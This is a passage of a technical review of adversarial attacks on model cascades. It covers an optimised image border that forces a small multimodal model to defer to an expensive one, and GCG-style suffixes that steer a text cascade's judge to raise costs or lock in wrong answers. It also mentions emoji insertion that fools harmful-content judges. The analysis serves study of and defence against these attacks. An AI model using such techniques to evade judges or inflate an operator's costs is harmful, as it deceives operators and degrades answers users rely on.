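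*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) uses two separate loss terms to make a model uncertain while keeping its answer stable. That attack plants a backdoor in a text model by fine-tuning it, so the attacker has to change the model itself. When a prompt contains the trigger, one term pushes the probabilities of the answer options towards uniform, and the other keeps the original answer on top. DeepSloth's tilt towards the correct label serves a similar purpose. The Forced Deferral Attack needs only one term because its target already keeps the order of the tokens from the model's own logits. Training brings the model's distributions closer to the target but doesn't guarantee the same order, so the weak model's answer can still change on a framed image. This doesn't hurt the attack if the cascade defers the query.

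The claim about the strong model is harder to justify. The strong model never receives the weak model's probabilities, and the objective has no term for the strong model's answer. A better target can therefore affect the strong model only by changing the pixels of the frame. Perhaps a frame that completely flattens the weak model's probabilities needs patterns so dominant that they interfere with other models too. That would fit Liu and colleagues' argument, but their ablation compares only the accuracy of whole cascades, which also depends on how many queries each frame causes the cascade to defer.

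### A modest temperature over a large vocabulary

With three options, a temperature of 3 only lowered the top probability from 0.84 to 0.53. A language model, however, chooses among its entire vocabulary at every step. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the language models on which Qwen3-VL builds have a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. Gemma 4's vocabulary has about 262,000. Even if each of these tokens gains only a tiny probability, the total can be large.

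For example, suppose one token has an invented logit of 20 and 150,000 others each have a logit of 0. The top token is e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as each of the others. The others have a combined weight of only 150,000, so the top token's probability is 0.9997. Dividing the logits by 3 takes the cube root of those odds, which makes the top token only 786 times as likely as each of the others. Its probability falls to 786 / (786 + 150,000), or about 0.005. It is still by far the most likely token, but a model sampling from this distribution would pick a different one 99.5% of the time.

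The size of the fall depends heavily on the top token's lead. With N rivals that all trail by g, the earlier formula for the top probability becomes

p_top = 1 / (1 + N × exp(−g/T))

which drops below one half when g is smaller than T × ln N. For 150,000 rivals, that point is a lead of about 12 at T = 1 and about 36 at T = 3. In the same invented setting, other leads and temperatures give these top probabilities:

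| Lead over all rivals | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 30 | above 0.9999 | 0.956 | 0.128 | 0.012 |
| 40 | above 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.80 | 0.128 |

With real logits, a few tokens usually score close to the top one and many score far below it, rather than falling into two neat groups. The true targets therefore vary from one position to the next, and a token whose logit is far above the others keeps most of its probability. An actual frame can still produce very low values. On the MMMU benchmark, Gemma's average answer probability fell from 0.87 to 0.04.

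Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose between temperatures of 3 and 4. They chose 3 for Gemma and either 3 or 4 for Qwen, depending on the dataset.

### The border

The trigger could take other shapes. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Phi*, compared noise, a patch and a border for an attack that changes the opinions a multimodal model expresses about a picture. Noise added to the whole image is the least visible, but on a new image it pushes some pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 255. The attacker has to cut these off, which damages the pattern. A patch and a border both avoid this problem. A patch may cover something important, but a border leaves the picture visible. Liu and colleagues, who share an author with that study, add that a patch in one corner would hide what the question is about in some images and miss it in others, while a border stays clear of the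 centre on all sides.

They build the framed image as

x̃(δ) = b ⊙ δ + (1 − b) ⊙ r(x_I)

where x_I is the original image and r(x_I) is a copy shrunk to fit inside the frame. The mask b is 1 on the border and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term fills the border with the trigger, and the second fills the interior with the shrunken image. The whole picture therefore survives at a slightly lower resolution.

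In the experiments, the framed image is 448 by 448 pixels, with a frame 16 pixels wide. This leaves 416 by 416 pixels for the picture, which loses about 7% of its width and height. The frame takes up 27,648 of the 200,704 pixels, or about 14%. Each frame pixel has three colour values, so the attacker can adjust 82,944 numbers. The only limit on them is that a sigmoid function keeps them within the valid range.

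Training takes a modest amount of compute. Gemma's run has 2,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 128,000 framed images in total, and Qwen's has 600 steps with 32 examples each, or 19,200. Both weak models are small (Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters), so the attacker doesn't need the hardware of a large laboratory.

Universal frames predate multimodal chat models. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) trained one to make an image classifier choose wrong labels. On photographs 224 pixels wide, a 4-pixel frame cut accuracy from 76% to 0.1%. It did so even when the photograph was first shrunk to make room for the frame, as in the Forced Deferral Attack. A frame of random pixels left accuracy at 67% and a black frame left it at 72%, so the optimised pattern caused almost all of the damage. Heat maps showed that the edges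 of the framed photographs influenced the label most.

The frame can affect multimodal models in a similar way. Their image encoders are transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and let information pass between all of them. The frame can therefore change how the encoder represents the middle of the chart without covering it. In Qwen3-VL, the patches are 16 pixels wide, the same width as the frame. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the model then merges each block of two by two patches into one token. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for reading long texts as images, a 448-pixel square becomes 196 tokens. The outermost ring contains 52 of them, and each combines patches from the frame with at least one from the picture. The frame therefore covers 14% of the area but contributes directly to 27% of the image tokens.

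Gemma 4 resizes the whole image, including the frame, before encoding it. With a limit of 280 image tokens, one of its supported settings, the procedure in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* would enlarge a 448-pixel square to 768 pixels per side. The frame would grow to about 27 pixels wide and no longer line up with the patches. Resizing can weaken a frame that was trained without it. When Żołna and colleagues rescaled photographs after adding such a frame, accuracy recovered from 11% to 56% with a one-pixel frame but stayed near 1% with a four-pixel frame. If an attacker includes resizing in training, the frame can adapt to it.

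Nothing in the training protects the strong model's answer from the frame except the intact picture and, possibly, the flattened target. It may help that the two models in each family use different image encoders, because a frame fitted closely to one encoder should disturb another less. Gemma 4 E2B's encoder has 150 million parameters and the larger 26-billion-parameter Gemma's has 550 million, while Qwen3-VL-2B uses a smaller encoder than its 32-billion-parameter relative. This difference helps an attacker with access to the weak model, who wants the frame to confuse only that model. An attacker who has to train on a related model needs the frame to carry over to the operator's weak model but not to the strong one, even though all three may come from the same family.

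## What the forced deferral experiments measured

Liu and colleagues tested the frame on cascades from two model families. Gemma 4 E2B answers first in one, with Gemma 4 26B as the strong model, and Qwen3-VL-2B answers first in the other, with Qwen3-VL-32B as the strong model. On framed images, both cascades sent nearly every query to the strong model, even when the operator had meant to send only a tenth. Both cascades also answered more questions correctly than they did without the attack.

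### Test questions, thresholds and baselines

The questions come from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench, a general test of visual perception and reasoning, MMMU, with its college-level questions, and ScienceQA, which covers school science. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with an image and an answer that a program can mark. After this filtering, the test sets differ greatly in size:

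| Benchmark | Training questions | Test questions | Value of one test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 931 | 117 | 0.85 points |
| MMMU | 7,269 | 910 | 0.11 points |
| ScienceQA | 6,218 | 2,017 | 0.05 points |

The experiments used thresholds that were set on clean data and left unchanged during the attack. Replies were limited to 64 tokens and had to begin with the option letter, so neither model could write out its reasoning before answering.

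Liu and colleagues compare the frame with two simpler attacks. One blurs the whole image. The other adds an instruction before the question, telling the model to compare the two most plausible options and try to refute its first choice. A user could carry out either attack without any training, but nobody optimised them against the weak model, so they are easy to beat. The baselines do not include a frame of random pixels, like the one Żołna and colleagues tried on their image classifier, which would have been a more demanding control.

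### How many queries moved

With the frame, the reroute rate was close to 1 at most of the calibrated deferral rates. This held on all three benchmarks, for both weak models and all three confidence scores. Blur left the rate near that of the clean cascade, and the added instruction raised it only moderately.

The fewer queries a cascade is calibrated to send to the strong model, the more it saves and the more an attack can raise its costs. At a calibrated rate of 10%, a reroute rate near 1 means that almost all of the other 90% also go to the strong model. At 50%, the attack can at most double the number of strong-model calls. With the prices used earlier, 1 for the weak model and 10 for the strong one, the average cost per framed query rises from 2 to 11 at the 10% rate and from 6 to 11 at the 50% rate.

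Liu and colleagues report reroute rates but not compute use, which would differ a lot between the two model pairs. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, a model card that covers the whole family, the strong 26B model uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters for each token, and the weak E2B model has 2.3 billion effective parameters. If compute per token is proportional to the parameters in use, the strong model needs only about 1.65 times as much compute as the weak one. At a 10% calibrated rate, the attack would then raise average compute from 1.17 to 2.65 times that of the weak model alone, a factor of 2.3. For the Qwen pair, with 2 and 32 billion parameters, the same estimate gives a rise from 2.6 to 17 times, a factor of 6.5.

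By this measure, the Gemma cascade stops saving compute once it defers more than 39% of queries, even with no attacker. At the 50% setting, which the study also uses, sending every query to the strong model would use less compute than running the cascade. The estimate ignores the memory needed to hold all 25.2 billion parameters and the different sizes of the image encoders, so the real cost ratio could be higher. Even when the reroute rate is near 1, the effect on the operator's bill depends heavily on which two models the cascade uses.

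### How far confidence fell

Queries are rerouted because the weak model's confidence drops sharply. On MMMU, the average probability of the answer token fell from 0.87 to 0.04 for Gemma and from 0.73 to 0.09 for Qwen. Plots of the individual scores show that the whole distribution shifted down, so a few extreme images do not explain the averages. The other two scores also fell for both models on every benchmark, though by less.

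A probability of 0.04 is too low to result only from uncertainty between the options. If a model spread all its probability over four option letters, the most likely letter would have at least 0.25, and with ten letters at least 0.1. So on most framed images, Gemma must have given much of its probability to tokens that are not option letters. This fits the flattened training target, which can spread most of the probability over the whole vocabulary.

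The agreement scores point the same way. The attacked averages, from 0.24 to 0.30, are close to the floor of 0.2 that comes from counting each of the five replies against itself. Removing these self-pairs gives the average overlap between different replies:

overlap = (25 × score − 5) / 20

Gemma's clean score of 0.55 on MMMU corresponds to an overlap of 0.44, and the attacked scores correspond to overlaps between 0.05 and 0.13. Replies to the same framed image therefore shared hardly any words, although each was supposed to be an option letter and a short explanation.

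The frame apparently disrupts the whole reply, which is a cruder effect than making the model uncertain between two answers. This is no disadvantage to the attacker, but it makes these experiments poor evidence that a frame can lower confidence without changing the weak model's answer. The image-classifier attacks described earlier show this effect much more clearly.

### Why the attacked cascade answers better

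At a calibrated rate of 10%, with answer probability as the score, the clean Gemma cascade got 87 of the 117 MMBench questions right, an accuracy of 0.744. Under attack it got 105 right, or 0.897. The frame raises accuracy by sending the better model questions that the clean cascade leaves to the weak one, not by making either model more capable. The clean cascade keeps about nine tenths of the weak model's answers, including many that are confident and wrong.

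The size of the gain depends on how many queries move and how much better the strong model does on them:

gain ≈ share of queries moved × (strong model's accuracy on them with the frame − weak model's accuracy on them without it)

In the MMBench example, the gain is 0.154 and the share moved is about 0.9, so the strong model must have been about 17 points more accurate on the questions that moved. If the frame also spoiled the picture for the strong model, this difference would shrink or turn negative. The formula also shows why an attacker gains less when the operator already defers many queries. At a calibrated deferral rate of 50%, the clean cascade gets 102 questions right and the attacked one 106.

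With only 117 questions, the four-question difference could easily be chance. The 18-question difference is less likely to be. The attacked cascade got 12 questions wrong, so at most 12 can have gone from right to wrong. In that worst case, 30 must have gone from wrong to right, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times. The evidence is much stronger on the two larger benchmarks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.402 to 0.551 on MMMU (about 136 more right answers) and from 0.748 to 0.873 on ScienceQA (about 252 more).

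For the Gemma cascade at a calibrated rate of 30%, Liu and colleagues also report the accuracy of the strong model working alone. The attacked cascade nearly matched it on MMBench, at about 90%, and closed much but not all of the gap on MMMU and ScienceQA. Since the attack sent almost every query to the strong model, the frame and the smaller picture inside it probably account for most of the remaining difference.

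The strong models also seem to have performed well below their best on MMMU, for reasons unrelated to the frame. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* reports 76.0% on MMMU and 87.6% on MMBench's English questions for the 32-billion-parameter model. The attacked Qwen cascade got 59.7% and 88.9%. The MMBench figures differ by less than two questions, but the MMMU figures are 16 points apart. Google DeepMind reports 73.8% for the 26B Gemma model on MMMU Pro, a harder version of the benchmark, while the attacked Gemma cascade got 55.1% on MMMU.

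Different question selections may explain part of these gaps. The 64-token limit on replies, with the answer letter first, probably explains more, because many college-level problems need several steps of working. In a service that lets the strong model reason at length, a forced deferral could improve accuracy more for the user and cost the operator more per query. The weak model's score might also come from a long reply in such a service, and nobody has tested whether a frame can lower a score produced that way.

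### Other strong models

An attacker may know the weak model but not the strong one. Liu and colleagues therefore paired each weak model with the strong model from the other family. This can't change which queries the cascade defers, since the weak model and the threshold stay the same, but it can change the answers. The results below are accuracies at a calibrated rate of 10%, with answer probability as the score:

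| Weak model and benchmark | Clean cascade | Attacked, Gemma 26B as strong model | Attacked, Qwen 32B as strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B, MMBench | 0.744 | 0.897 | 0.880 |
| Gemma E2B, MMMU | 0.402 | 0.551 | 0.591 |
| Gemma E2B, ScienceQA | 0.748 | 0.873 | 0.956 |
| Qwen 2B, MMBench | 0.802 | 0.906 | 0.889 |
| Qwen 2B, MMMU | 0.420 | 0.567 | 0.597 |
| Qwen 2B, ScienceQA | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.949 |

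Accuracy under attack depends almost entirely on the strong model, as expected if that model answers nearly every query. Across the table, changing the weak model and its frame changes accuracy by at most 0.016. On ScienceQA, for example, Gemma 26B scores 0.873 on images with the frame trained against Gemma's weak model and 0.876 with the frame trained against Qwen's.

The previous section raised the concern that a frame trained on a weak model might confuse a strong model from the same family. These results show no sign that a shared family matters much to the strong model's answers. Gemma 26B did slightly worse with its own family's frame on all three benchmarks, by 0.009, 0.016 and 0.003, while Qwen 32B did slightly better with its own family's frame on two of the three.

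Liu and colleagues write that the attack improves on the clean cascade in all these cross-family cases. But in their figures, accuracy falls from 0.884 to 0.876 for Qwen's weak model on ScienceQA. The clean cascade gets 0.938 at a calibrated rate of 30%, so the loss there would be about six points.

The comparison is also uneven. The clean figure for Gemma on MMBench matches the cascade with a strong model from the same family, and the other rows appear to follow the same pattern. The cross-family columns therefore mix the effect of the attack with the effect of replacing the strong model. Gemma's rise on ScienceQA from 0.748 to 0.956 is partly due to Qwen 32B being better at that benchmark than Gemma 26B. A user who forces a deferral gets whichever strong model the operator runs, and on some questions that model may be no better than the cascade without the attack.

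### New datasets

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to know what kind of questions the service receives. They trained a frame for Qwen's weak model on MMBench and used it unchanged on MMMU and ScienceQA. At calibrated rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, it sent nearly every query to the strong model, about as many as frames trained on those benchmarks did. The training run used only 931 MMBench questions, each about 20 times, so an attacker can make a reusable frame from a small collection of ordinary images.

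This result covers one weak model and one score, answer probability, and all three benchmarks use the same two-line prompt. The experiments therefore show that the frame works on unfamiliar pictures and subjects, but not that it works on free-form questions or in a conversation of several turns. Liu and colleagues list open-ended tasks and longer interactions among the open problems.

### Which parts of the attack matter

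Liu and colleagues varied the frame width, the temperature and the training objective in turn, always with the Gemma cascade on MMBench, the smallest test set. They measured system accuracy rather than the reroute rate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Accuracy can stay low either because the cascade deferred too few queries or because the strong model couldn't read the framed image.

Comparing two thresholds helps separate these causes. Each model gives the same reply to a given frame at any threshold, so accuracy can change only if some queries switch from the weak model to the strong one. If accuracy rises a lot between a calibrated rate of 10% and one of 50%, the attack must have left many queries with the weak model at 10%.

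Applied to the training objective, the comparison gives a fairly clear answer:

| Attack | Answer probability, 10% | Answer probability, 50% | Agreement, 10% | Agreement, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.744 | 0.872 | 0.744 | 0.866 |
| Frame, flattened target | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.887 | 0.906 |
| Noise over the whole image, flattened target | 0.863 | 0.897 | 0.752 | 0.863 |
| Frame, maximum entropy | 0.726 | 0.842 | 0.744 | 0.838 |

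The frame that Liu and colleagues trained to maximise entropy did no better than no attack. They argued against this objective partly because it harms the strong model's answer. But with answer probability as the score, accuracy rises by nearly 12 points, or about 13 questions, between the two thresholds. At least that many queries were still with the weak model at 10%, so much of the failure came from the frame not lowering confidence enough. The figures don't explain why training towards maximum entropy worked so badly. The failure does partly make up for the missing random frame, because it shows that an optimised border around a picture is not enough to raise accuracy.

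Noise over the whole image worked fairly well against answer probability, but at 10% it gained only one question against the agreement score. An attacker who doesn't know which score the operator uses is better off using the frame.

The results for width fit a trade-off in which a wider frame causes more deferral but leaves the strong model a smaller picture. A 4-pixel frame covers about 3.5% of the image. With inverse perplexity as the score, accuracy was 0.855 at a calibrated rate of 10% and 0.906 at 50%, so some queries stayed with the weak model. A 32-pixel frame covers 27%. With answer probability as the score, accuracy was 0.872 at both rates, which suggests that the cascade was already deferring nearly everything and that the strong model was losing accuracy on the smaller picture. With the default 16-pixel frame, accuracy was 0.897 at 10% and 0.906 at 50% with either score.

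Liu and colleagues reasonably call the 16-pixel frame the most stable choice, but the ranking of neighbouring widths is much less certain. With answer probability, the 4-pixel frame answered one fewer question correctly than the default at 10% and two more at 50%. The 32-pixel frame's loss at 10% was three questions. A new random selection of 117 questions could reverse any of these differences. A few reported values, such as 0.887 and 0.842, don't correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 117, so they are probably averages, but Liu and colleagues report no margins of error.

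A temperature of 3 gave the best results overall. Temperatures of 1 and 2 gave weaker attacks, and 4 and 5 brought no further improvement. The weak result at 1 is expected, since training at that temperature does not optimize the frame to lower confidence. The choice between 3 and 4 is based on the same small test set and matters less than using a temperature well above 1.

### What other researchers have found

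As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Forced Deferral Attack. The closest independent evidence comes from Khanmohammadi and colleagues, who altered images to manipulate the confidence of four multimodal models. Their results seem at first to cast doubt on the reusable frame. When they applied one fixed alteration to every image, its effect on AUROC, which measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, differed from that of equally strong random noise by at most 0.024. Alterations made separately for each image lowered AUROC by 0.41 to 0.71.

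The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the attackers worked under different limits. Khanmohammadi and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, while the frame is visible and its pixels can take any value. The studies also used different measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering all ten example scores from the first section by 0.3 would leave it unchanged but raise the reroute rate from 30% to 70%. A fixed pattern that lowers every score equally could therefore ruin a cascade without showing up in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' results.

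Their findings on transfer between models are more relevant to an attacker who lacks the operator's weak model. Alterations made for one model lowered that model's AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76, but lowered another model's by at most 0.05. AUROC is less likely to have hidden a transferred effect here, because the attack pushes right and wrong answers in opposite directions, and any effect that carried over should disturb their order. The test used small alterations and only two source models, and it doesn't settle whether a conspicuous frame would carry over between closely related models.

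Liu and colleagues ran all their cascades themselves, so they knew which weak model each one used. An attacker would first have to find out or guess which weak model a commercial service uses. No one has published a test of the frame on such a service.

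## Attacks on text cascades that raise cost or lock in wrong answers

An attacker can also stop a cascade from deferring, so that it keeps a wrong answer the strong model would have corrected. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an attack on text cascades that can either do this or raise cost, depending on one setting. These cascades process no images and use a judge instead of a confidence score to decide when to defer, so the results apply to multimodal cascades only by analogy.

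### A judge in place of a threshold

The cascades follow the design of FrugalGPT, a text cascade from 2023. The weak model answers the query, and the judge, a small language model such as BERT or GPT-2, reads the query and the answer together. The judge accepts the answer or passes the query to the strong model. In one test task, the weak model labels news headlines about gold by the direction of the price. For "Gold falls on low demand, global cues" it correctly answers "down", and the judge accepts the answer.

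Language models that assess other models' output are easy to fool. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes one that instructs a model to insert emojis into its reply. The emojis break words into unusual tokens, which makes the judge that screens the reply worse at recognising harmful content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that trivial replies, which it calls "master keys", draw false positive verdicts from a range of judges. These judges grade or screen answers and don't route queries, but a cascade that accepts a bad answer fails in the same way.

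In a cascade, the attacker usually writes only the query, but that text reaches the judge both directly and through the weak model's answer, which the judge also reads.

### A suffix in two parts

Sun and colleagues add a short string of tokens, a suffix, to the end of the query. One part, δ^f, is meant to make the weak model answer wrongly. The other part, δ^g, is meant to steer the judge. The attack builds the parts alternately, so after two rounds the query x has become

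x′ = x ‖ δ₁^f ‖ δ₁^g ‖ δ₂^f ‖ δ₂^g

where ‖ means "followed by". The appendix gives a length of two tokens for each part, eight in total, though the ablation study refers to a default of 20. To find the tokens, the attack uses a standard search method called GCG. It uses gradients to pick promising replacements, tests 512 candidates at each step and keeps the best, for up to 300 steps per part.

If an attack targets only the weak model, the judge can still detect the wrong answer and pass the query to the expensive model. Attacking only the judge may achieve little if the weak model's answer is right. Optimising the two attacks separately and joining them doesn't solve this, because the weak model also reads the tokens meant for the judge, and they can change its answer back to the correct one.

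In one published example, a suffix helped the cascade. The weak model first gave a wrong answer for "Gold to platinum ratio hits all-time highs", and the judge passed the query to the strong model. With the suffix attached, the weak model answered correctly and the judge accepted its answer, so the cascade didn't call the strong model.

To prevent such repairs, the attack ranks candidates for the judge's part in this order:

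1. It prefers tokens that leave the weak model's current answer unchanged.
2. If there are none, it prefers tokens that keep a wrong answer wrong, even if the wrong answer becomes a different one.
3. If there are none of those either, it ignores the weak model and picks whatever steers the judge best.

The search selects a candidate that satisfies a higher priority even if another would have a larger effect on the judge. According to the appendix, it restarts up to three times before dropping the constraint. Sun and colleagues found that the attack did more damage to both accuracy and cost with the rule than without it.

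The attacker needs the internals of both the weak model and the judge, as well as the correct answer to the query. The search also takes a lot of compute. As written, the algorithm runs separately for each query, and with four parts it can test up to 4 × 300 × 512 = 614,400 candidates. Many searches will stop earlier, but an attacker who only wants to raise the operator's bill would normally use far more compute than they cause the operator to use. Liu and colleagues' frame avoids this problem because it works on any image after one training run.

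Several of the suffixes added to headlines about falling prices contain words that suggest a rise, such as "climb", "rose" or "gain". A careful human reader might hesitate over some of the altered headlines too, so part of the measured damage on this task may come from changed content rather than a weakness of cascades.

### What the pass-rate setting does

The goal of the judge's part of the suffix depends on whether the weak model still answers correctly after the first part of the attack. If it does, the goal is always deferral, meaning that the judge passes the query on. If the weak model answers wrongly, the goal is deferral with probability p and acceptance of the wrong answer with probability 1 − p.

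At p = 1, the attack therefore tries to send every query to the strong model, which raises cost. At p = 0, it tries to keep all the wrong answers and give away all the right ones. If a is the share of queries that the weak model still gets right, the reroute rate that the attack aims for is

a + (1 − a) × p

On the gold headlines, the suffix reduced the accuracy of GPT-2, the weak model, to 16%. For p = 0, 0.4 and 1, the formula gives target reroute rates of 16%, 50% and 100%, and the measured rates were 21%, 46% and 84.5%. The attack thus controls the judge fairly well, with the largest error at p = 1.

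A cascade that keeps the weak model's wrong answers and defers its right ones is worse than one that never defers. *Gatekeeper* (2025), which proposes a way to tune small models for use in cascades, includes this pattern among the worst cases for a cascade. The strong-model calls add cost but cannot raise accuracy, because the weak model would have answered every deferred query correctly, and the strong model may get some of them wrong. A perfectly executed attack at p = 0 would therefore reduce the cascade's accuracy to the weak model's accuracy under attack, or lower.

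### What the attack achieved

Sun and colleagues used nine datasets covering text classification, question answering, sentence writing, arithmetic and harmful requests, with 200 queries in each test set. They count 12 model architectures and 33 cascade configurations, 23 with two models and ten with three. The configuration lists include 21 different models, not counting judges. The tables comparing values of p cover only three configurations. The others appear only in transfer tests, where the attacker builds the suffix on one cascade and uses it on another.

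The abstract of results gives three maxima, each from a different setting:

| Maximum | Setting | Cascade | Task | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy down 84.6% | p = 0 | three models | SQuAD2.0 (questions about a text) | 81.0% to 12.5% |
| Token cost up 148.9% | p = 1 | two models | SQuAD2.0 | 102.4 to 254.9 |
| Running time up 108.9% | p = 1 | two models | CommonGen (sentences from given words) | 2.02 to 4.22 seconds |

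All three are relative changes, so the 84.6% fall in accuracy is a fall of 68.5 percentage points. The 84.6% appears in the paper's description of a two-model cascade, but it comes from the table for three-model cascades. Among two-model cascades, the largest fall on a task with right and wrong answers is 81.0%, also on SQuAD2.0. Token cost is a weighted count of input and output tokens, multiplied by model size and divided by query length, so it has no natural unit.

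No single attack produced all three numbers, and a cascade cannot suffer the worst accuracy and the worst cost at once. The SQuAD2.0 results for the two-model cascade, which pairs Qwen2.5-3B with the much larger Phi-3.5-MoE, show the trade-off:

| Setting | Accuracy | Reroute rate | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cascade | 84.0% | 42.0% | 102 |
| Strong model alone, clean queries | 86.5% | 100% | 277 |
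| Random suffix | 68.5% | 77.5% | 215 |
| Suffix against weak model only | 70.0% | 87.0% | 243 |
| Suffix against judge only | 53.5% | 60.5% | 168 |
| Joint attack, p = 0 | 16.0% | 26.0% | 61 |
| Joint attack, p = 0.4 | 41.0% | 51.5% | 141 |
| Joint attack, p = 1 | 66.0% | 91.0% | 255 |

The joint method matters much more for accuracy than for cost. At p = 0 it lowers accuracy to 16%, while the best attack on a single component leaves it at 53.5%. But even a random suffix raises token cost by 110%, about three quarters of the maximum increase, and attacking the weak model alone produces over 90% of that maximum. A judge that works properly defers more when the weak model makes more mistakes, so an attacker can raise cost without fooling the judge.

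Optimisation helped more on other tasks. On the gold headlines, a random suffix raised token cost by 25%, while the joint attack at p = 1 raised it by 67%. The judge-only attack is a poor comparison for cost because it defers right answers and keeps wrong ones, as at p = 0. Sun and colleagues don't report a judge-only attack that tries to make the judge defer everything, which would be the closest text equivalent of the Forced Deferral Attack.

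In all ten two-model tests, the cascade's token cost stayed slightly below that of sending every clean query straight to the strong model, even at p = 1. The attack removes most of the cascade's saving.

Another difference from the frame is that accuracy also falls at p = 1, from 78% to 63% on the gold headlines. The strong model receives the suffix too, and suffixes made at p = 0 reduced its standalone accuracy from 76% to 63%. This attack would not help a user who wants a better answer at the operator's expense, but it could help someone who wants to waste the operator's money or disrupt the service.

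In a three-model cascade, the effect depends on which judge the attacker targets. On SQuAD2.0 at p = 0, attacking the first judge reduced accuracy to 12.5%, and attacking the second reduced it to 28.5%. At p = 1, attacking the first judge raised cost by 88%, and attacking the second raised it by 120%. A query that gets past the first judge may still stop at the medium-sized model, so the second judge more directly determines whether the most expensive model is called. On harmful requests, attacked cascades also complied more often than the strong model did when attacked alone.

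### Wrong answers that never reach the strong model

Premature acceptance, the aim at p = 0, directly threatens answer integrity. The attack cut the reroute rate on the gold headlines from 55% to 21%, so at least a third of all queries lost a check by the strong model that they would otherwise have had. Routing integrity also fails on those queries.

The operator may not notice, because the bill goes down. In the SQuAD2.0 example, token cost fell by 40% while accuracy dropped by 68 points. An alarm for unusual spending would miss this, and a dashboard might even show it as an efficiency gain.

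A user has little reason to want wrong answers to their own questions, but someone who wrote the text being processed might. In the earlier product-review example, a seller could write a review that the small model misreads with high confidence. The customer's filter would then drop that row without sending it to the large model. This example is hypothetical, and nobody appears to have tested such an attack on Snowflake's system.

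In a cascade with a confidence score, the equivalent is an overconfidence attack. Ledda and colleagues tested several on image classifiers. The most effective one in most cases pushed each image towards the label the model already favoured, which reduced the measured uncertainty without reducing accuracy. A group of five separately trained models was no more resistant than a single model with random variation built in.

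Making a cascade accept a new wrong answer in place of a right one is harder than raising the score of an answer that is already wrong. Ledda and colleagues observed that uncertainty rises as an attack moves an image towards a wrong label and falls only after the label has changed. An attacker who stops halfway would therefore trigger a deferral, so locking in a new error requires pushing the image well past this uncertain zone.

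Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured more directly how often models accept wrong predictions. They trained models to recognise ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and dogs, then showed them photographs of house numbers. The models were supposed to reject any prediction with confidence below 0.9, and since house numbers belong to none of the ten categories, every accepted prediction was wrong. Changing the photographs by about four brightness levels out of 255 cut one model's rejection rate from 90% to 2%. The rate fell much less for others, from 95% to 81% for one method and from 98% to 90% for a group of models with adversarial training.

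If rejected images had been sent to a strong model, nearly all the house numbers would have stayed with the first of these classifiers. But these were image classifiers, and the attacker had full access to them. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' altered images had a similar effect on multimodal language models, but no one seems to have measured how many wrong answers a complete multimodal cascade would keep as a result.

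### Where a cascade's extra errors come from

Sun and colleagues argue that cascades are inherently more vulnerable than their strong model. They start by splitting the errors according to which model answers. For two models, let K be the event that the cascade keeps the weak model's answer. The cascade's error rate is then

P(cascade wrong) = P(K) × P(weak wrong | K) + P(not K) × P(strong wrong | not K)

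where the vertical bar means "given that". If the strong model answered everything, its error rate over the same two groups would be

P(strong wrong) = P(K) × P(strong wrong | K) + P(not K) × P(strong wrong | not K)

The last terms are identical, because the strong model answers the deferred queries in both cases. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

P(cascade wrong) − P(strong wrong) = P(K) × [P(weak wrong | K) − P(strong wrong | K)]

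The cascade's errors exceed its strong model's by the number of extra errors the weak model makes on the queries it keeps. Suppose the weak model keeps 70 of 100 queries and gets 7 of them wrong, where the strong model would have got 4 wrong. The cascade then makes three more errors than the strong model, because the strong model answers the other 30 queries either way. With more than two models, the difference is the sum of these extra errors over every model before the last.

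The formula holds with or without an attack, so an attacker can widen the difference by increasing the share of queries that the cascade keeps or by making the weak model worse on those queries relative to the strong one. Both happened on the gold headlines at p = 0. The share kept rose from 45% to 79%, and the cascade's accuracy fell to 23%, while the strong model alone still got about 63% right with the suffix attached. Given this gap of about 40 points, the weak model's error rate on the kept queries must have been about 51 points higher than the strong model's (0.40 / 0.79).

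Sun and colleagues' conclusion that a cascade always does worse than its strong model depends on an assumption. The strong model must be at least as accurate as each weaker model on the queries that weaker model keeps, and strictly more accurate than at least one weaker model. They call this assumption mild because operators put more capable models later. But a higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee it, because the judge selects queries that the weak model is likely to get right. With a perfect judge, the weak model would make no errors on the queries it keeps, so the strong model couldn't be more accurate on them, and the cascade would do at least as well as the strong model.

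This selection can be strong. *Model Cascading* (2022), an earlier study of text classifiers, reports a case where the small model's accuracy was 33% lower on the queries it passed on than on those it kept.

The study's data contradict the assumption. On clean gold headlines, the cascade got 78% right and the strong model 76%. GPT-2 answered 90 of the 200 headlines and must have got four more of them right than the strong model would have, even though its accuracy over all headlines was 48%. Two other cascades with the same strong model reached 79.5%. In the other nine two-model tests on clean data, the strong model beat the cascade, but only by one to six queries out of 200. Any inherent disadvantage is therefore small, and most of the vulnerability comes from what an attacker can do to the judge and the weak model.

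*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also contradicts the assumption. It combined two models of similar size after adjusting their confidence scores to make them comparable. The combination was more accurate than either model alone, including on ImageNet. By the formula, the model that answered first must have been more accurate than the second on the queries it kept.

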